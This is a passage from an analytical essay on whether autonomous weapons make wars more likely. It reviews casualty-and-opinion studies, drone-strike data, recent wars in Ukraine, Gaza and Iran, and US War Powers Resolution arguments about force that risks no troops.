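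Suppose each loss of a crewed aircraft has a 1 percent chance of leading to war, and each loss of a machine has a 0.4 percent chance, roughly the ratio between CNAS's two figures for retaliation. Ten crewed losses would then carry about a 10 percent chance of war, and 20 machine losses about 8 percent. If fast automated responses added just 0.2 percentage points to the risk from each machine loss, the 8 percent would rise to about 11 percent. Several experiments have found that losing a machine is less likely to lead to escalation, but a small added risk from automated responses, which no experiment has measured, could cancel most or all of that benefit.

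Remotely piloted drones probably encourage restraint on balance, because people still control both the aircraft and the response. That balance would shift as governments let machines decide when to fire, especially if both sides did so in the same waters or airspace. Breaking Defense (2024) reports on a tabletop game, run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, about how American uncrewed aircraft and ships could avoid collisions with China's. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China rejected them or agreed and then broke them. Such rules can reduce accidental encounters, but they can't stop a government from sending drones to provoke its rival, and restrained retaliation makes that use more attractive.

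## Historical record: casualties, drone strikes and AI-assisted wars

Dawes's argument assumes that concern for soldiers and foreign civilians has prevented some wars and shortened others. If it hasn't, weapons that weaken this concern would change little. Soldiers' deaths clearly reduce public support for a war, but it is harder to show that losing support ends wars, and harder still to show that the fear of losing it prevents them.

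### Casualties and public support

In *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973), John Mueller compared polls from the Korean and Vietnam wars with the number of American casualties up to the date of each poll. In both wars, support fell by about 15 percentage points each time total casualties rose tenfold, whether from 100 to 1,000 or from 10,000 to 100,000.

If the same pattern held in future wars, weapons that cut casualties from 10,000 to 1,000 would preserve 15 points of support, and cutting them from 1,000 to 100 would preserve another 15. But the pattern doesn't apply to a war without any casualties, because zero can't rise tenfold. Autonomous weapons might allow an attacker to fight such a war, and the polls from Korea and Vietnam can't show how much support it would keep.

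A running total also never falls, so anything else that wears down support over time can look like an effect of casualties. Gartner and Segura (1998), in *War, casualties, and public opinion*, reanalysed Mueller's data using recent casualties as well as the total. They found that recent losses mattered when the total was accelerating, and that earlier researchers had overstated the importance of the total alone. Suppose two wars have each killed 1,000 soldiers in ten months. The first killed 100 every month, while the second's monthly deaths rose from 10 to 190. Mueller's measure treats the two wars alike, but Gartner and Segura's finding suggests that the second government has lost more support.

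For the Iraq War, by contrast, Bahador and Walker found that total casualties explained the fall in public support better than recent casualties did. Their paper, *Did the Iraq War Have a Body Bag Effect*, used more than 400 polls from the war's first six years. The result held both when the fighting was getting worse and when it was easing. One possible reason is that American news reports usually gave the running total of deaths.

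Gartner and Segura (2021) also re-examined the Korean and Vietnam wars and found that the timing of casualties and the location of the soldiers' home towns predicted public opinion better than national totals did. Machines have no home towns, so replacing soldiers with them would remove the losses that people are most likely to notice, as well as lowering the national total.

Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler thought researchers who counted casualties had overlooked what people expected the deaths to achieve. Their evidence on Iraq included interviews with 8,588 American adults between October 2003 and November 2004. People tolerated more deaths if they thought the war was right, and above all if they expected it to succeed. The Korean War is some evidence for this. Public support rose after American forces stopped the Chinese offensive and began their own, even as American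 deaths passed 20,000, according to a commentary on History News Network. Before the Tet Offensive of 1968, a clear majority of Americans wanted to continue or escalate the war in Vietnam, although more than 10,000 had died there.

If Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler are right, a weapon can raise support for a war by making victory look likely, even if soldiers still die. It may also do little to raise support for a war that is plainly failing. Autonomous weapons could both make victory look more likely and reduce casualties, since governments would buy them to win as well as to protect their troops. The polls back the premise that casualties reduce support for a war, but they don't show that casualties are what voters care about most.

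### From lost support to the end of a war

Governments can keep fighting for years after the public has turned against a war. By August 1968, most Americans told Gallup that sending troops to Vietnam had been a mistake, but the last combat troops did not leave until 1973. By 2006, most thought the same about Iraq. George W. Bush responded to the worsening war by sending more than 20,000 additional troops in 2007, and American forces stayed until the end of 2011.

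Smaller commitments have ended faster. A truck bomb in Beirut killed 241 American servicemen in October 1983, and Ronald Reagan withdrew the Marines from Lebanon in February 1984. Like Clinton's withdrawal from Somalia, this fits the view that deaths matter most when a government has little at stake. But two days after the bombing, American troops invaded Grenada. Planning had begun before the bombing and the Grenadian forces were weak, but the loss of 241 men did not deter Reagan from starting a war he expected to win quickly.

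The deaths of soldiers can also provoke a government to fight, though Dawes counts concern for soldiers only as a restraint. In February 2020, an air strike killed 36 Turkish soldiers in northern Syria. Majalla's *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics* describes how Turkey retaliated with drones that destroyed dozens of tanks and air defences and killed hundreds of Syrian soldiers, if not more. Turkey escalated because it had lost people, and the drones let it do so without risking pilots. If it had lost machines instead, it might have retaliated less forcefully, as Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest.

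The war in Afghanistan is some evidence that low casualties make wars longer. From 2015 on, fewer than 30 American service members died there in most years, and the United States stayed until 2021. Few voters pressed for an immediate withdrawal. But the United States also left while its losses were low, so casualties can't explain the timing of its exit. Leaders had other reasons to stay, including the fear that the Afghan government would collapse, as it did in August 2021.

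Wars that never happened are harder to study than wars that went on too long. Researchers can study polls and death counts from Vietnam, but there is no list of the wars that presidents rejected because too many soldiers would die. Rwanda is a plausible case, since the genocide began only months after American soldiers were killed in Somalia. A few such cases can show that fear of casualties has sometimes kept a country out of war, but not how often, so they can't be used to predict how many more wars there would be without it.

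### Has concern for foreign civilians stopped a war?

The evidence here is thinner. Civilian deaths have changed how governments fight. In February 1991, American bombs killed more than 400 civilians in a Baghdad shelter that planners had mistaken for a command post. Commanders then sharply restricted strikes on the city. But the war continued, and the ground offensive began 11 days after the bombing.

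In April 1996, Israeli shells killed more than 100 Lebanese civilians who had taken refuge at a UN compound in Qana. A ceasefire followed within ten days, but Israel and Hezbollah were fighting again long before Israel left southern Lebanon in 2000. The case supports Dawes's argument only in part, because the argument concerns a government's own people and much of the pressure for the ceasefire came from foreign governments.

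The United States supplied and refuelled the Saudi-led air forces that bombed Yemen from 2015, with very little danger to its own troops. Reports of civilian deaths helped turn members of Congress against this support, as did the Saudi murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. Congress voted in 2019 to end American involvement, but Donald Trump vetoed the resolution. Concern for foreign civilians had helped win the vote even though few Americans were in danger, but there were too few votes to override the veto. Ending American support would not have forced Saudi Arabia to stop.

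None of these cases shows that concern for foreign civilians stopped a war by itself, and the same concern has also helped to start wars. NATO's 1995 bombing campaign in Bosnia followed the massacre at Srebrenica and a mortar attack on a market in Sarajevo. Half of Dawes's argument depends on this concern restraining countries from going to war. That restraint may never have been strong, so autonomous weapons might not weaken it much.

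### Armies that replace soldiers with equipment

Autonomous weapons would continue a long trend towards armies that spend more on equipment and need fewer soldiers. Kant expected citizens to avoid war because they bear its burdens. In *Democratic Militarism* (2014), the political scientist Jonathan Caverley examined how relying on equipment changes which citizens of a democracy bear them. When a country fights mainly with soldiers, much of the burden falls on ordinary families. When it fights mainly with equipment, the burden falls on taxpayers. In an unequal country the rich pay most of the tax, so the typical voter can benefit from a war that other people mostly pay for.

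Suppose a war is worth $70 to each voter and costs an average of $100 per voter. If everyone bears an equal share of the burden, as they might with a random draft, voters will reject the war. If the government buys machines instead, and the typical voter pays only $40 in tax because the rich pay more, most voters will support a war that costs the country more than it is worth, even if they all care about soldiers' deaths.

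Caverley used surveys from several countries, data on military spending and conflict, and case studies of Victorian Britain, the United States in Vietnam, and Israel. The case studies show how his mechanism could work, but these countries fought for many reasons at once. About 58,000 American soldiers died in Vietnam despite the heavy use of equipment there. His theory also implies that if a special tax to pay for each war fell mainly on the rich, most voters would have little reason to object to the war. An equal charge on every household would restrain voters more but would be harder on the poor.

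A much larger dataset suggests that the cost of war only weakly affects how often countries fight. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, combined records of military spending and armed conflict in 161 countries over 75 years. They counted a conflict in any year when fighting between a government and an opponent caused at least 25 battle deaths. They compared each country with itself over time, so permanent differences between countries, such as a hostile neighbour, don't distort the result.

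They found that a 12 percent rise in a country's military spending was associated with a 3.4 percent fall in its own war casualties and a 1.8 percent rise in total battle deaths each year. Military spending seems to shift deaths onto the opponent, as Dawes expects autonomous weapons to do. But the rise in spending had no measurable effect on the risk of conflict in the next few years. Ten years later, the risk was about 2 percent lower than average. Since countries were in conflict in 26 percent of the years studied, that is a drop of roughly half a percentage point.

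Within these averages, the same rise in spending lowered the long-run risk by 3.6 percent in democracies but went with a 0.84 percent increase in autocracies. This difference matters to Dawes's argument. It fits the view that safer soldiers are more dangerous under rulers who want to attack, although the increase is very small. Benmelech and Monteiro note that countries spend more when they expect a war, which makes spending look more dangerous than it is. The true effect in autocracies could therefore be zero.

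Benmelech and Monteiro describe their result as a weak link between the cost of war and its frequency. They think the link is weak mainly because conflicts persist, since the best predictor of conflict in one year is conflict in the year before. In the worked bargaining example, each point off the attacker's cost added 1.25 percentage points to the chance of war, but the real effect is probably much smaller. However, their data combine spending on soldiers, pensions and tanks, and most of the conflicts were civil wars. Military spending also raises the cost of war for opponents, which may deter them and hide any greater willingness to attack by the country doing the spending. A weapon that removed nearly all of one side's casualties would be a far bigger change than the 3.4 percent they measured.

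### American drone strikes

Drones let the United States attack people in countries where it had few or no troops. According to R&D World, reporting on a paper by Horowitz and two colleagues, the United States carried out about 50 drone strikes between 2001 and 2008 and about 450 between 2009 and 2014. These figures leave out the main war zones. The MIT Center for International Studies cites a wider count of more than 14,000 American strikes since September 2001, most of them in Afghanistan.

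The campaign in Pakistan peaked in 2010 with well over 100 strikes and ended in 2018. Strikes in Yemen peaked in 2017, and the US military reported 63 strikes in Somalia in 2019. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation, recorded strikes in all three countries until early 2020. Its counts for Yemen and Somalia include some attacks by other aircraft and by missiles.

| Country | Strikes | People killed | Civilians among them |
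|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, from 2004 | 430 | 2,515 to 4,026 | 424 to 969 |
| Yemen, from 2002 | 336 | 1,020 to 1,389 | 174 to 225 |
| Somalia, from 2007 | 202 | 1,197 to 1,410 | 12 to 97 |

Official counts of civilian deaths are much lower than independent ones. In 2016, the Obama administration reported 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities from January 2009 to the end of 2015. It estimated that they killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 civilians. By that estimate, civilians made up at most about 5 percent of the dead. The administration acknowledged that independent groups estimated between 200 and slightly more than 900 civilian deaths.

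Part of the gap comes from deciding who counts as a civilian. In 2012, the New York Times reported that officials counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. The Obama administration denied this when it published its figures. Journalists and independent groups had to rely on local reports from dangerous places, so they may have counted some fighters as civilians. Voters couldn't settle the disagreement, and in 2019 Trump removed the requirement to publish annual figures for strikes outside war zones. If voters don't know how many foreign civilians their government has killed, their concern for those civilians can't restrain it.

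Callamard, whom Dawes quotes on the "myth of a surgical strike", addressed that myth in a 2020 report to the UN Human Rights Council. She objected that missiles can miss, that even an accurate one can kill the wrong people if the intelligence is bad, and that outsiders can seldom check who died. In August 2021, an American drone hit a car in Kabul that its operators had been following for hours. The weapon worked as designed, but the operators had misidentified the driver, an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. An autonomous weapon could make the same mistake if people gave it poor criteria for choosing targets.

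Callamard also described a change in who owned armed drones and whom they killed. By 2020, at least 102 countries had military drones, and about 40 had armed ones or were trying to get them. In January 2020, an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. Earlier American strikes had mostly targeted members of armed groups, but Soleimani was a senior official of a state that could hit back. Five days later, Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq housing American troops. Using a drone kept its crew out of danger but did not protect American soldiers elsewhere from retaliation.

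### Would the attacks have happened anyway?

The number of strikes rose from about 50 to 450, and the yearly rate rose twelvefold, from about 6 to 75. This is weaker evidence for Dawes than it appears, because the increase coincided with a new president and a larger drone fleet, and some of the strikes replaced attacks that the United States would have made by other means.

The United States decided to use force in Somalia before its first confirmed drone strike there. In January 2007, crewed American gunships attacked suspected al-Qaeda members in the country. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts* dates the first confirmed drone strike in Africa to June 23, 2011, when an American drone attacked a convoy carrying two leaders of the militant group al-Shabaab near the Somali port of Kismayo.

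The American campaign in Pakistan suggests the opposite. In September 2008, American commandos crossed from Afghanistan to raid a Pakistani village. Pakistan protested loudly, and the United States relied on drones for most of its later attacks. It is hard to believe that it would have sent commandos across the border hundreds of times. Drones probably allowed a longer campaign than any realistic alternative, but the danger to soldiers was not the only obstacle to a ground campaign. Pakistan also objected to foreign troops, which fits Di Nucci's doubts about why governments prefer drones.

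To count the extra attacks, a researcher would need to know how many raids or bombing runs the president would have approved without drones. If 100 of 450 drone strikes replaced other attacks, drones would have caused 350 extra attacks, but if 400 did, they would have caused only 50. Accounts of individual decisions can help narrow this range, though the records are mostly secret. An extra strike also doesn't always mean an extra war. The United States treated its strikes in all three countries as part of a conflict with al-Qaeda and its allies that had begun in 2001.

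### Do countries with armed drones fight more?

The American campaigns are no longer typical. *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) reports that American operations caused the vast majority of drone-strike deaths from 2009 to 2018 but only 16 percent in 2021. From 2018 to 2023, the number of states using drones rose from 16 to 40, and the number of non-state groups that had launched a drone attack rose from 6 to 91.

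This spread gives researchers many more countries to compare, but the countries that buy armed drones differ from those that don't. *A global time-series analysis of armed uninhabited aerial vehicle proliferation* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) studied purchases from 1994 to 2019 and found that security threats such as terrorism were one of the drivers. A country's political system made no significant difference until 2010, but afterwards non-democracies became more likely to seek and obtain the weapons. Majalla reports that nine of the ten countries that analysts expected to acquire armed drones next were in long-running territorial disputes or fighting internal wars.

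Comparing countries that buy drones with countries that don't can be badly misleading. In an invented example, 20 of 100 countries have serious disputes and a 10 percent chance of fighting in any year, while the other 80 have a 1 percent chance. If 15 of the first group and 5 of the second buy drones, the buyers will fight at a rate of 7.75 percent a year and the rest at about 1.6 percent, a difference of almost five times, even though drones have changed nothing. Comparing each country with itself before and after the purchase accounts for its permanent disputes, but not for the tension that may have led it to buy drones that year.

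Hung's master's thesis, *The Small-State Drone Advantage* (2024), found no statistically significant link between having armed drones and the chance of an international crisis involving small states. The thesis covers pairs of countries from 2000 to 2020 and controls for wealth, military capability, political system and alliances. In the main estimate, having drones was associated with a 0.9 percentage point increase in the chance of a crisis, with a standard error of 2.3 points.

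That estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect. The usual margin of error runs from a decrease of about 3.6 percentage points to an increase of about 5.4. Pairs without drones had a crisis in about 4 percent of years, so the result is compatible with drones more than doubling the risk or nearly eliminating it. Hung also had to date ownership from a country's first use of drones in combat, because purchase dates were often unavailable. A country that bought drones and stayed at peace therefore counted as having none, which would tend to make drones look more dangerous than they were. Hung suggests that some small states may have deterred attacks with their drones while others became more aggressive, and that the two effects cancelled out.

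*Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, or Are They Counterproductive* examined eighteen countries that had armed drones between 2001 and 2019. According to the MIT Center for International Studies, acquiring them led to about six fewer terrorist attacks and 31 fewer deaths from terrorism a year, although the size of the effect varied with the method. This counts against the prediction by Gartzke and by Simmons-Edler and colleagues that weaker opponents will respond to machines with terrorism. But it also gives governments another reason to use drones. If attacks abroad don't provoke revenge at home, governments have less reason to fear retaliation, which might otherwise restrain them when their own soldiers aren't at risk.

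In 2016, many specialists expected drones to matter little in wars between states. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann argued that the drones of the time were slow and could not defend themselves. According to Disanto (2016), they also thought drones could make disputed borders safer by letting each side watch the other. In their summary for War on the Rocks, they distinguished six uses of drones, including counterterrorism, domestic repression and wars between states, and expected the effects to differ by use.

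A war in 2020 soon cast doubt on the prediction about wars between states. That September, Azerbaijan attacked Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, a disputed region that Armenians had controlled since the 1990s. According to Majalla, Azerbaijan flew old An-2 biplanes by remote control so that Armenian crews would switch on their radars, then destroyed the radars with Israeli Harop drones. It lost 11 biplanes this way. Armed drones also helped its artillery find targets, and Azerbaijan won in six weeks.

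The war is better evidence that drones made Azerbaijan more powerful than that they made fighting safer for its soldiers. Azerbaijan lost more than 2,700 soldiers by its official count, but it broke a defence that had held for a generation. Majalla argues that drones "do not cause conflict so much as they enable it". Armenia may not have recognised how far the balance of power had shifted, and so refused concessions it might otherwise have made.

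### Cheaper intervention in civil wars

Most countries that use armed drones have used them in civil wars. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies counts at least 900 strikes in 15 African countries since 2011, with more than 3,000 deaths. ADF's *African Militaries' Growing Drone Use Takes a Heavy Toll on Civilians* (2025) cites a count by Drone Wars UK, a British research group, of nearly 1,000 civilians killed in 50 incidents since late 2021. Inkstick's *Drones Are Ramping Up Death Tolls in African Conflicts* reports that more than half of the incidents and deaths were in Ethiopia. Drone Wars UK recorded only strikes that harmed civilians, so its figures can't show what share of all strikes did so. But the average of about 20 civilian deaths per incident is hard to reconcile with drones' reputation for precision.

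Dawes's claim mostly doesn't cover these deaths, because the governments were bombing people in their own countries. Foreign intervention fits it better. Schwartz and colleagues argue that drones make intervention politically easier because the intervening state risks few casualties, and that drones cost less than most alternatives. In Sudan, Iran supplied drones to the army and the United Arab Emirates supplied them to the rival Rapid Support Forces. China sent drones to Myanmar's military government but was reluctant to send troops. In the eastern Congo, Rwandan drone strikes helped the M23 rebels capture the city of Goma in early 2025. M23's earlier revolt, in 2012 and 2013, had no air support and failed.

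Schwartz and colleagues also think drones make civil wars more likely to begin, since rebels can build an air force from aircraft that cost a few hundred or a few thousand dollars each. They expect these wars to last longer because rebels can resist for longer, outside powers keep both sides supplied, and constant surveillance makes it hard for either army to advance. They suggest that cheap drones made Ethiopia's government less willing to negotiate. But they accept that governments can use surveillance to stop a rebellion early, and that drones can produce a quick victory when only one side has many of them.

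They argue from cases and do not estimate how many more civil wars drones have caused. Congo and Sudan both had long wars before cheap drones existed, and Rwanda had backed Congolese rebels with its own troops. Still, the evidence that drones make intervention easier is the closest match to Dawes's mechanism. Autonomous drones could strengthen the effect because a country that received them would need fewer trained pilots.

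### Ukraine

Russia's war against Ukraine shows that two armies can use machines on an enormous scale and still suffer heavy casualties. Schwartz and colleagues report that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and claimed it would produce up to 4 million in 2025. By 2026, autonomous drones and ground robots had also become a source of tactical advantage, according to Jungherr and colleagues. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in January 2026 that about 1.2 million Russian soldiers and between 500,000 and 600,000 Ukrainian soldiers had been killed or wounded or had gone missing since the invasion.

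Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 with a large army, including tanks and paratroopers, and its leaders seem to have expected a quick victory. Drones didn't cause the decision to invade, and their mass use came later. In Hung's account, Ukraine relied at first on large Turkish TB2 drones, but Russia learned to shoot them down, and both sides turned to small commercial drones and cheap exploding ones. The number of Ukrainian drone manufacturers grew from seven to at least 80 in about two years.

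Drones probably made the war in Ukraine longer. They helped a smaller army hold off a larger one, and constant surveillance made it dangerous for either side to advance. Dawes proposes a different cause, the safety of soldiers, but both governments kept fighting despite huge losses. A quicker end would have meant a Russian victory, so the longer war wasn't simply a harm to Ukraine.

Russia's behaviour is harder to reconcile with the premise that casualties restrain governments. Vladimir Putin has continued a war of choice through losses that would have ended many American interventions. But he has paid some attention to the public. When he called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country, and he then relied mainly on well-paid volunteers and prisoners. He seems to have cared less about how many soldiers died than about whose families they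 came from. A reliable supply of autonomous weapons would make him less dependent on recruits, and might make a ruler like him more willing to fight for longer.

### Gaza and Iran

In Gaza and Iran, armies have used AI mainly to find targets for people to approve. Because a person makes the final decision, at least formally, the software is not an autonomous weapon. The two wars can show how the pace of attack changes when machines do much of the analysis, but not whether governments become more willing to go to war.

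Israel went to war in Gaza after Hamas attacked it in October 2023, and it would surely have fought without AI. Israel's Gospel system recommended buildings to strike, and its Lavender system marked people as suspected militants. The Israeli magazine +972 and the news site Local Call reported in 2024 that Lavender had marked 37,000 people early in the war, and that officers decided how many civilian deaths to accept, routinely allowing 5 to 20 for each suspected junior militant. The Israeli military denied this and said it assessed each strike to limit harm to civilians.

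The United States attacked Iran in 2026 using the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets. According to press accounts, American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 5,000 in the first ten days. A White House tally on April 8 put the total at more than 13,000 after 38 days. The pace fell from about 1,000 targets on the first day to an average of about 440 a day over the next nine days, and to fewer than 300 a day after that.

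Jungherr and colleagues note that reports credited AI with letting the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in so short a time. These reports are reasonable evidence of the pace, but they don't measure AI's contribution. Planners had studied Iran for decades, and a large force of aircraft and missiles was ready to attack. The pace also fell after the first day, which suggests that software was not the only limit. A controlled comparison would need a similar force attacking a similar country without Maven, and no such war exists.

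At such a pace, even a low error rate would mean many mistakes. An attack on a school in Minab killed about 170 civilians, most of them children, and investigators examined whether AI played a part. Central Command emphasised that people made the final targeting decisions. But a staff that approves hundreds of targets a day has little time for each, so human approval may do less to prevent mistakes than it did in slower campaigns.

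There is much less reason to think AI caused the war. The United States had already bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, using crewed bombers, and Iran had responded by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar. American leaders were therefore willing to attack Iran before the military used Maven in the 2026 campaign, and they knew Iran could hit back at their troops. Maven made targeting faster but did not remove the crews from the aircraft or the soldiers from nearby bases.

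AI could still have affected the decision indirectly. If planners told the president that they could destroy most of Iran's missiles before Iran could fire them, faster targeting would have made the war seem less risky. Evidence of this would have to come from the advice he received before the attack, such as estimates of American losses with and without the software, rather than from the number of targets hit afterwards.

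An incident in the spring of 2026 provides more direct evidence that AI can influence a decision to use force. That September, CNN reported that the US Special Operations Command had produced an intelligence report partly with AI, and that the report wrongly claimed a Chinese ship was carrying material for Iran's nuclear programme. American planes were already in the air to intercept the ship when further checks exposed the error. Officials nearly confronted China because they believed something false, not because keeping soldiers safe had made them more willing to fight. The incident therefore shows a danger of faulty AI rather than of weapons that work.

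## Legal records: official treatment of force that risks no troops

Two American administrations have cited the safety of their own troops in explaining why they did not need Congress's permission to use force abroad. These statements are unusually direct evidence that taking soldiers out of danger can weaken a political check on war. But presidents have also bypassed the same check while soldiers were dying.

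### The 60-day limit

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over Richard Nixon's veto, as American involvement in Vietnam was ending. A president who sends forces into "hostilities" without authorisation must report to Congress within 48 hours. He must then end the operation within 60 days unless Congress approves it, though he can take up to 30 more days to withdraw safely. The limit therefore does more to shorten unauthorised wars than to prevent them.

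The War Powers Resolution doesn't define "hostilities". Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* quotes the House committee that worked on the bill as saying it chose the word because it was broader than "armed conflict" and covered confrontations in which nobody had yet fired. In 1975, government lawyers gave Congress a narrower definition, in which American units had to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with an enemy. The difference matters most when the enemy can't shoot back, because bombing people who have no air defences is not an exchange of fire, regardless of how many die.

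The War Powers Resolution originally let Congress order forces home by a vote of both houses that the president could not veto. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1983, most lawyers have considered that power unconstitutional. Congress can still pass a joint resolution, but the president can veto it, as Trump did over Yemen in 2019, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each house. Judges have generally declined to rule on whether a president has exceeded the 60-day limit on hostilities, so in practice the president's own lawyers usually decide what "hostilities" means.

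### Libya in 2011

The United States and its allies began bombing Libya in March 2011 to protect civilians from Muammar Qadhafi's forces. In early April, NATO took command and the United States took a supporting role. When the War Powers Resolution's 60-day period ended on May 20, American forces were still refuelling allied aircraft, attacking air defences and firing missiles from Predator drones. In *Libya and War Powers* (2011), Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that these operations did not amount to hostilities.

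Koh gave four grounds. The mission was limited to supporting a NATO operation that the UN Security Council had authorised, American forces faced little danger, the fighting was unlikely to escalate, and the United States was using only modest force. He said he might have reached a different conclusion if any of these had been absent.

The safety of American troops was more important to Koh's argument than its place as one of four grounds suggests. He expected little escalation largely because there were no American ground troops. He also argued that the Congress of 1973 had been "principally concerned with the safety of U.S. forces" and with the danger of trapping them in a long war. But he contrasted Libya with Kosovo in 1999, where American aircraft delivered more than 23,000 weapons. By his reasoning, a campaign of that size would presumably have counted as hostilities even if the pilots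 had been safe from attack.

Koh denied that his theory made foreign deaths irrelevant, and said that Qadhafi was the greatest threat to Libyan civilians. None of his four grounds depends directly on the number of foreign deaths, though the amount of force used is a rough substitute. On his reading, the 60-day limit mainly serves one of Dawes's two restraints, concern for one's own soldiers, so a weapon that keeps those soldiers safe removes much of the reason to apply the limit.

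The administration needed a separate argument for starting the operation without a vote. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises presidents on the law, had concluded on April 1 that the planned fighting was too limited in "nature, scope, and duration" to be a war requiring prior approval. The office added that such wars typically expose American personnel to significant risk over a substantial period. Under this test, a president is less likely to need approval to start an operation that does not endanger American soldiers.

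The Office of Legal Counsel disagreed with Koh about the 60-day limit, according to reporting that Just Security cites. Koh (2011) accepted in his written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record*, that American forces were in an "armed conflict" in Libya under international law. If Congress meant "hostilities" to be a broader term than "armed conflict", it is hard to see how there could be an armed conflict without hostilities. Robert Chesney (2011), in *Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR*, thought Koh struggled with this point. The committee that heard Koh later approved a text stating that the Libya operation, including its drone strikes, constituted hostilities.

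That text never became law, and Congress neither authorised the operation nor ended it. Koh could also quote leaders of both parties who had seen no violation, including John Kerry, the committee's chairman, who said that no American was being shot at. Members of Congress may therefore find the argument from safety persuasive too, which would make the check weaker than a dispute between lawyers suggests.

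Koh's own examples show that danger to soldiers had not made earlier presidents accept the limit. The Reagan administration did not acknowledge hostilities in Lebanon after attacks had killed four marines, or in Grenada, where nearly 20 Americans died. The Clinton administration did not apply the limit in Somalia in 1993, although more than two dozen soldiers died there. But those deaths led Congress to act. In October 1983 it passed a law declaring that the time limit had begun to run in Lebanon, and allowed the marines to stay for 18 months. After the battle in Mogadishu, it cut off money for most operations in Somalia after March 1994. Soldiers' deaths seem to have restrained these presidents by alarming Congress, regardless of what the presidents' lawyers said about hostilities.

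### The boat strikes of 2025

On September 2, 2025, an American strike killed 11 people on a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was smuggling drugs. The White House reported the strike to Congress two days later, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ended on November 3. Shortly before that date, Elliot Gaiser, head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told lawmakers that the continuing strikes were not hostilities, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Euronews (2025).

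An unnamed senior official explained in a statement to the press that the law applied to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way" (Washington Examiner, *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated*). The strikes came largely from drones launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any Americans. The anonymous statement and the account of a private briefing are weaker evidence than Koh's testimony, because they may leave out other parts of the legal argument. But they agree with each other, and the White House supplied the statement.

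The official's 2025 argument goes further than Koh's because it depends almost entirely on the safety of U.S. forces. It would cover a campaign of any length or intensity, provided the people under attack could not hit back, whereas Koh's would not have covered an intense one. According to Harrison's *The Boat Strikes Aren't Part of a War. They're Murder* (2026), the United States had carried out 67 strikes and killed at least 223 people by late August 2026.

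Just Security first objects that Clinton reported missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan as hostilities in 1998, and that Trump himself did the same for strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018, though American forces were in little danger each time. It adds that Congress wrote the law while Nixon was bombing Cambodia, so it is unlikely to have meant to exempt air attacks. Its third objection is that the administration claimed to be in an armed conflict with the smugglers, which raises the same problem as Koh's written answer. Reason's *Trump Administration Insists Blowing Up Boats Is Not 'Hostilities'* argues that if the boats' crews could not endanger anyone, the United States had no grounds for killing them.

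Harrison rejects the debate about war powers because she thinks there is no war and the president is ordering summary executions. If she is right, the strikes are not an example of the more frequent wars that Dawes predicts. They do resemble a lower threshold for force, since the Coast Guard would usually have stopped a boat and arrested its crew. The drones may have mattered less than the official implied, because a smuggling boat could hardly have threatened a crewed jet either, and the same argument would have applied.

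The administration also used force without a vote in Congress when its troops were plainly in danger. *Emerging Technology and Presidential War Powers* (Ravert, 2026) recounts how American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. *Reasserting Congressional War Powers* (Ruhl, 2026) describes a new norm in which a president can invade a country without Congress's approval, and traces the rise of the broad view of presidential power back to the Korean War. More than 30,000 Americans died in that war, so the safety of troops can't be the main reason Congress lost influence.

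### A different argument for Iran

The war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, tested the 60-day limit again. Trump's report to Congress on March 2 set a deadline of May 1. Americans had already died, so the administration could not claim that its troops were out of danger. Instead, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators on April 30 that the clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire". The next day, Trump wrote to Congress that there had been no exchange of fire since April 7 and that hostilities had ended, according to Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026).

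Newsmax's *Hegseth* (2026) notes that the law has no provision for pausing the clock. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, told Talking Points Memo that the continuing naval blockade of Iran was an act of war and probably counted as hostilities (*White House Claims Iran War Has Been ‘Terminated,’ Despite Ongoing Blockade*). *Letter to OLC* (2026), from the Office of Senator Kelly, said both sides had kept using lethal force despite the ceasefire. By July the administration was notifying Congress of new military action, according to Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026). If the old hostilities had ended, as Trump claimed, the new action would give him another 60 days.

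The limit still had some political effect. On the eve of the deadline, the Republican senator Susan Collins voted for a resolution to halt the war and said she would not support fighting beyond 60 days, except to wind it down. CBS News reported that a growing number of Republicans wanted to start winding it down. The Senate rejected the resolution by 50 votes to 47, the sixth time such a measure had failed.

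The cases show that the safety of troops is a useful argument for avoiding the limit, but not a necessary one. FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, lists several other ways to avoid it, such as splitting a campaign into short operations or claiming that forces were already in the area when fighting began. Lawyers may also have supplied the arguments after the president had decided to continue. The White House treated the first boat strike as reportable and changed its position only as the deadline approached. A president who could not cite the troops' safety might have used another argument.

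All the drones in these cases had human operators. Autonomous weapons would fit the 2025 argument at least as well, and might support a new one. The law applies when a president introduces "United States Armed Forces" into hostilities, and a lawyer could claim that machines without crews or operators are not forces in that sense. A large autonomous campaign would still count as hostilities under Koh's reasoning, because of the force it used, but under the 2025 reasoning it would count only once the enemy could endanger Americans.

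### Rules for weapons and rules for starting wars

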